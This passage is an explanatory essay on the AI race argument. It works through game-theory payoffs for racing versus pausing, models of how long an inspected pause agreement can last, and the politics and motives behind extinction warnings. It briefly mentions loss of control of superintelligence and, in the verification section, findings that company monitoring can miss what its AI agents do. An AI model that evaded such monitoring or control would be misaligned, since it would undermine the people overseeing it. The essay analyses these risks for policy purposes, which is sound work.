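The argument can be put as a sum. Suppose a company has a chance *f* of building superintelligence before its rival. The risk of extinction is *a* if the company gets there first and *b* if the rival does. If the company stays in the race, the total risk is

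*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*.

If a careful company and its rival are equally likely to win the race, and the risk of extinction is 10% if the careful company wins and 20% if the rival does, the total risk is 15%. If the careful company stops, the rival wins and the risk is 20%, unless the rival changes its behavior. With nobody close behind, the rival might take more care. Stopping would lower the total risk if this extra care and the extra time brought the rival's risk below 15%.

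This example assumes the company is safer than its rival. If both have a 20% risk, the company adds no safety by staying in the race, and any time gained by stopping is a benefit. Every developer has reason to think of itself as the careful one, and at least some must be overrating themselves. Outsiders who accept the race argument in general can therefore still doubt it when a particular company uses it.

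80,000 Hours adds that pausing while rivals continue will soon set a company back further than it would now. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. Once a rival's AI can do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies working day and night, a one-month pause could put the company behind by several months of progress, and the rival would improve faster the further ahead it got. This is a reason to pause early, but also to doubt that a company will pause late, when models are most dangerous.

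### Two companies and a choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, question the belief that racing is always in a competitor's interest. They model two countries, but the same formula can describe two companies. Each company chooses to race or to pause for safety. Building a superintelligence first and safely is worth 1. Losing control of it costs both companies *C*, whoever built it. A company's expected payoff is

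P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*],

where *s* is the chance that its own system stays under control and *s*′ is the same chance for its rival. *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything and a safe defeat is worth nothing.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control and that a winner that paused has none. Suppose the two companies are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both have a good idea of what building a superintelligence requires. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins about 82% of the time. The formula gives these payoffs for one company.

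| What the two companies do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, losing control is only as bad as winning is good. The company does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). The rival faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

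When *C* is 4, each company fears losing control more than losing the race, and its best choice depends on what the other does. If the rival pauses, pausing is better than racing (0.50 against 0.20). If the rival races, racing is still less bad than pausing. Two outcomes are now stable, one where both companies pause and one where both race. Each company would gladly pause if it could be sure the other would too.

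In this example, the dilemma becomes a problem of trust when *C* passes about 1.6. Above about 8.9, pausing is better whatever the rival does, though when *C* is 10 it is only narrowly better if the rival races.

Pausing becomes more attractive if the companies are less sure what it takes to build a superintelligence, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling the uncertainty in the formula lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Pausing also becomes more attractive if a safe defeat is still worth 0.3 because the loser shares in the benefits. In that case the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

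An unequal race can be less stable. Suppose one company would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. Once *C* reaches about 1, that company is willing to pause even if its rival keeps racing, because it will probably win anyway. The company behind keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. Between these values only the leader pauses, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

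### What a company has to lose

The value of *C* depends on who is making the decision. A company that counts only money can lose no more than everything it has. If losing the race would also ruin it, a catastrophe adds no further loss, so *C* is close to zero and racing is the better choice. For the people who run the company, *C* includes their own lives and their families'. Someone who believes the extinction scenario and would be content to see a rival succeed safely probably has a *C* well above 1.6. The same company could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if its leaders consider only money, but a problem of trust if they also consider their own lives and families.

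It would help to know whether the leaders of AI companies would stop development if a named rival verifiably stopped too. They could answer privately, to someone both sides trusted. If most said yes, the obstacle would be coordination, and a mediator or a government could do a great deal to help. If most said no, appeals to common interest would achieve little, and only rules would slow the companies down.

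Roussel and colleagues may overstate how effective pausing is. In their model, a paused company can still win the race, and if it does, it has no chance of losing control. Suppose instead that a pause slows the company just as much but reduces the risk only from 15% to 10%. With *C* at 4, each company would get 0.05 if both paused, but a company that broke the agreement while the other paused would get 0.13. The agreement would then fail even though both companies feared a catastrophe more than defeat.

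In the model, the race is also a single choice that ends when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race involves many decisions, that more competitors would probably leave less room for a pause, and that the loser might later build its own superintelligence.

### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries after they have agreed to pause. The follower is six months behind the leader and makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower soon runs out of methods to copy and has to rely on its own slower research, so it takes longer than six months to catch up.

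If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the time it needs is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is how many times faster copying is than its own research at the start. If *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 13%, *T* is about 12 months. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, also gives the leader 12 months.

In the model, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If both pause for 24 months and continue their safety research, it falls to 6.7%.

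These hazard levels are assumptions based on the same illustrative inputs as Gan's model of pacing, so they are not evidence that a race would end badly four times out of five. If Gan assumes a 25% risk for a single developer at full speed instead of 75%, the risk from a race is 28%.

The results for a 12-month pause bear more directly on the race argument. The probability is 27% if both countries pause and 29% if only the leader does. Pausing alone is almost as good here because the leader restarts before the follower overtakes it, then finishes first with an extra year of safety knowledge. The race argument is much stronger against a leader that pauses for longer than its lead allows.

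Both results depend on the assumption in Gan's main case that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other, perhaps by some defensive action. If the follower instead continues until it builds its own system, the probability is 79% after a 24-month joint pause and 94% after a pause by the leader alone. In that case, a temporary pause is of limited use unless the follower also becomes more careful. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader, the 94% would fall to 62%.

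### Why the time runs out

The agreement weakens as it goes on, even if both sides keep it. Each country keeps getting more and better chips during the pause, so a country that cheats in the second year has more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, and can catch up with the paused leader sooner. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

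To deter cheating, inspectors need a reasonable chance of discovering it within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, and 1.0 in an open race, which is also what it gets if the other side catches it and restarts. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance *c* of detection satisfies

2.5 ≥ 1.0*c* + 3.2(1 − *c*),

which is true once *c* is about 32%. Deterrence thus needs far less than certain detection. But inspectors with less time must look harder to have the same 32% chance, and this costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so it won't pay more than that for inspections. In the example, the cost reaches this limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause.

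| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| It takes two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

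The 24-month pause that reduces the risk to 6.7% would therefore outlast the agreement by about five months. The agreement would last long enough if inspections were cheaper, or if the two countries also promised to do the same safety research. The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, but his finding that an agreement which lets chips accumulate has to be checked more strictly every year does not. If the agreement also limited the number of chips, the checks would not have to tighten as quickly, which supports MIRI's wish to track and cap them.

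The last row of Gan's table is discouraging for companies, because rivals in the same country may be close in both capability and computing power. If two rivals are equal, one that secretly breaks an agreement to hold back moves ahead at once, so the agreement can hold only if a short lead isn't decisive. Companies do have one advantage over the countries Gan describes, which can punish cheating only by racing again. A government could fine a company that cheats, seize its chips or prosecute its executives.

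### Law, verification, China and Washington

Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a violation. A government could remove this obstacle by exempting safety agreements, or by requiring the slowdown itself so that companies would not need an agreement. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to pace development as soon as possible. Companies can also pause separately or fix their own security problems without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer.

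Verification is harder because an outsider can see whether a company has released a model, but not easily whether it is training one. OpenAI's pauses became public because the company announced them. Inspectors would need access to data centers and records, and the weaknesses METR and Redwood found suggest that even a company's own monitoring can miss what its agents do. Gan's 32% figure partly addresses this problem, since inspectors don't have to catch every violation. But Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that everyone believes their findings. A government that disputed the evidence could delay the response until it was too late.

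Competition with China is the most common reason given for not slowing down. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump said in September that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He considers fears about AI overblown. He and President Xi did agree that their countries would share information about AI's dangers and coordinate safety efforts, which is much less than a joint pause.

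If Trump is right about the size of the lead, it also gives the United States time to pause. In Gan's model, a country that is six months ahead can halt for up to a year before a rival overtakes it. Only a country with a small lead, or none, has to choose between safety and staying ahead. A stronger version of the objection is that nobody knows the exact size of the lead, and a government that overestimates it could pause for too long and lose it.

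The form of restraint also matters because of China. In Gan's model, some domestic rules increase the total danger when a foreign rival is racing. A monthly cap on risk raises the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule that keeps new models out of AI research raises it to 87%. Both slow the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up. If the leader instead uses 5% of its computing power for capabilities and 25% for safety throughout, the probability falls to 41%. The cap that the AI Futures Project favors works in this model only if the rival slows down too.

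Roussel and colleagues expect governments to become more willing to stop development as they grow more afraid of losing control. They cite open letters from researchers, new government institutes for AI safety, and a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence suggests that concern has grown. But a government acts on its own estimate of the danger, and by September the American president had publicly rejected the researchers' estimate. A frightened public can change the government's position through elections, though probably more slowly than AI is advancing.

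### The charge of self-interest

Many people suspect companies warn of extinction because the warnings help them. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts customers and investors. The warnings could also lead to strict rules that burden small companies more than large ones. LeCun, for example, has accused Amodei of exaggerating the danger to get open models outlawed.

A speaker's motives don't settle whether a claim is true, but they do affect how much weight to give a claim that nobody else can check. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that companies would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. On hearing a warning, they should raise their estimate to 25%. If they decide that companies would issue warnings 90% of the time in either case, because fear helps sell their products, the warning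 isn't evidence either way, and they should keep their estimate at 10% rather than lower it.

Much of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting a company. METR's staff examined records of the Hugging Face attack themselves. Anyone can check the algebra in Roussel and colleagues' model, so it doesn't matter much that two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It would matter more if readers had to take their word for the 15% risk. A company's claim that its own unreleased model is extremely dangerous, or perfectly well behaved, deserves the most suspicion.

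Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than words. Coxon gave up shares that would soon have vested. OpenAI says that its new security standards caused great cost and delay to its research. Those setbacks make it unlikely that the August pause was only publicity. But the announcement also publicized OpenAI's exceptionally capable hacking model, which the company released within weeks, so the publicity may have partly made up for the setbacks.

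The charge that Anthropic supports regulation to protect its position is best judged separately for each rule. A ban on open models would remove some of its competitors. The compulsory wait between models that Amodei proposes would mostly restrict the leading companies and give others time to catch up. A leading company that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to ask for that wait.

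People who dismiss the danger also have interests. LeCun runs a company that competes with the developers he criticizes, and American officials want their country's industry to stay ahead. Anyone who rejects the warnings because of the motives behind them would have to reject the reassurances for the same reason.

The race argument deserves the same scrutiny, because it implies that the responsible choice for a frontier developer's staff is also the one that pays them best. This doesn't prove them wrong, and Gan's model gives some support to the fear of falling behind for too long. A company that sincerely believes the argument could show it by promising in advance to stop if named rivals stopped, and by letting outsiders decide whether they had. It would give up little by making this promise if its rivals really would never stop.
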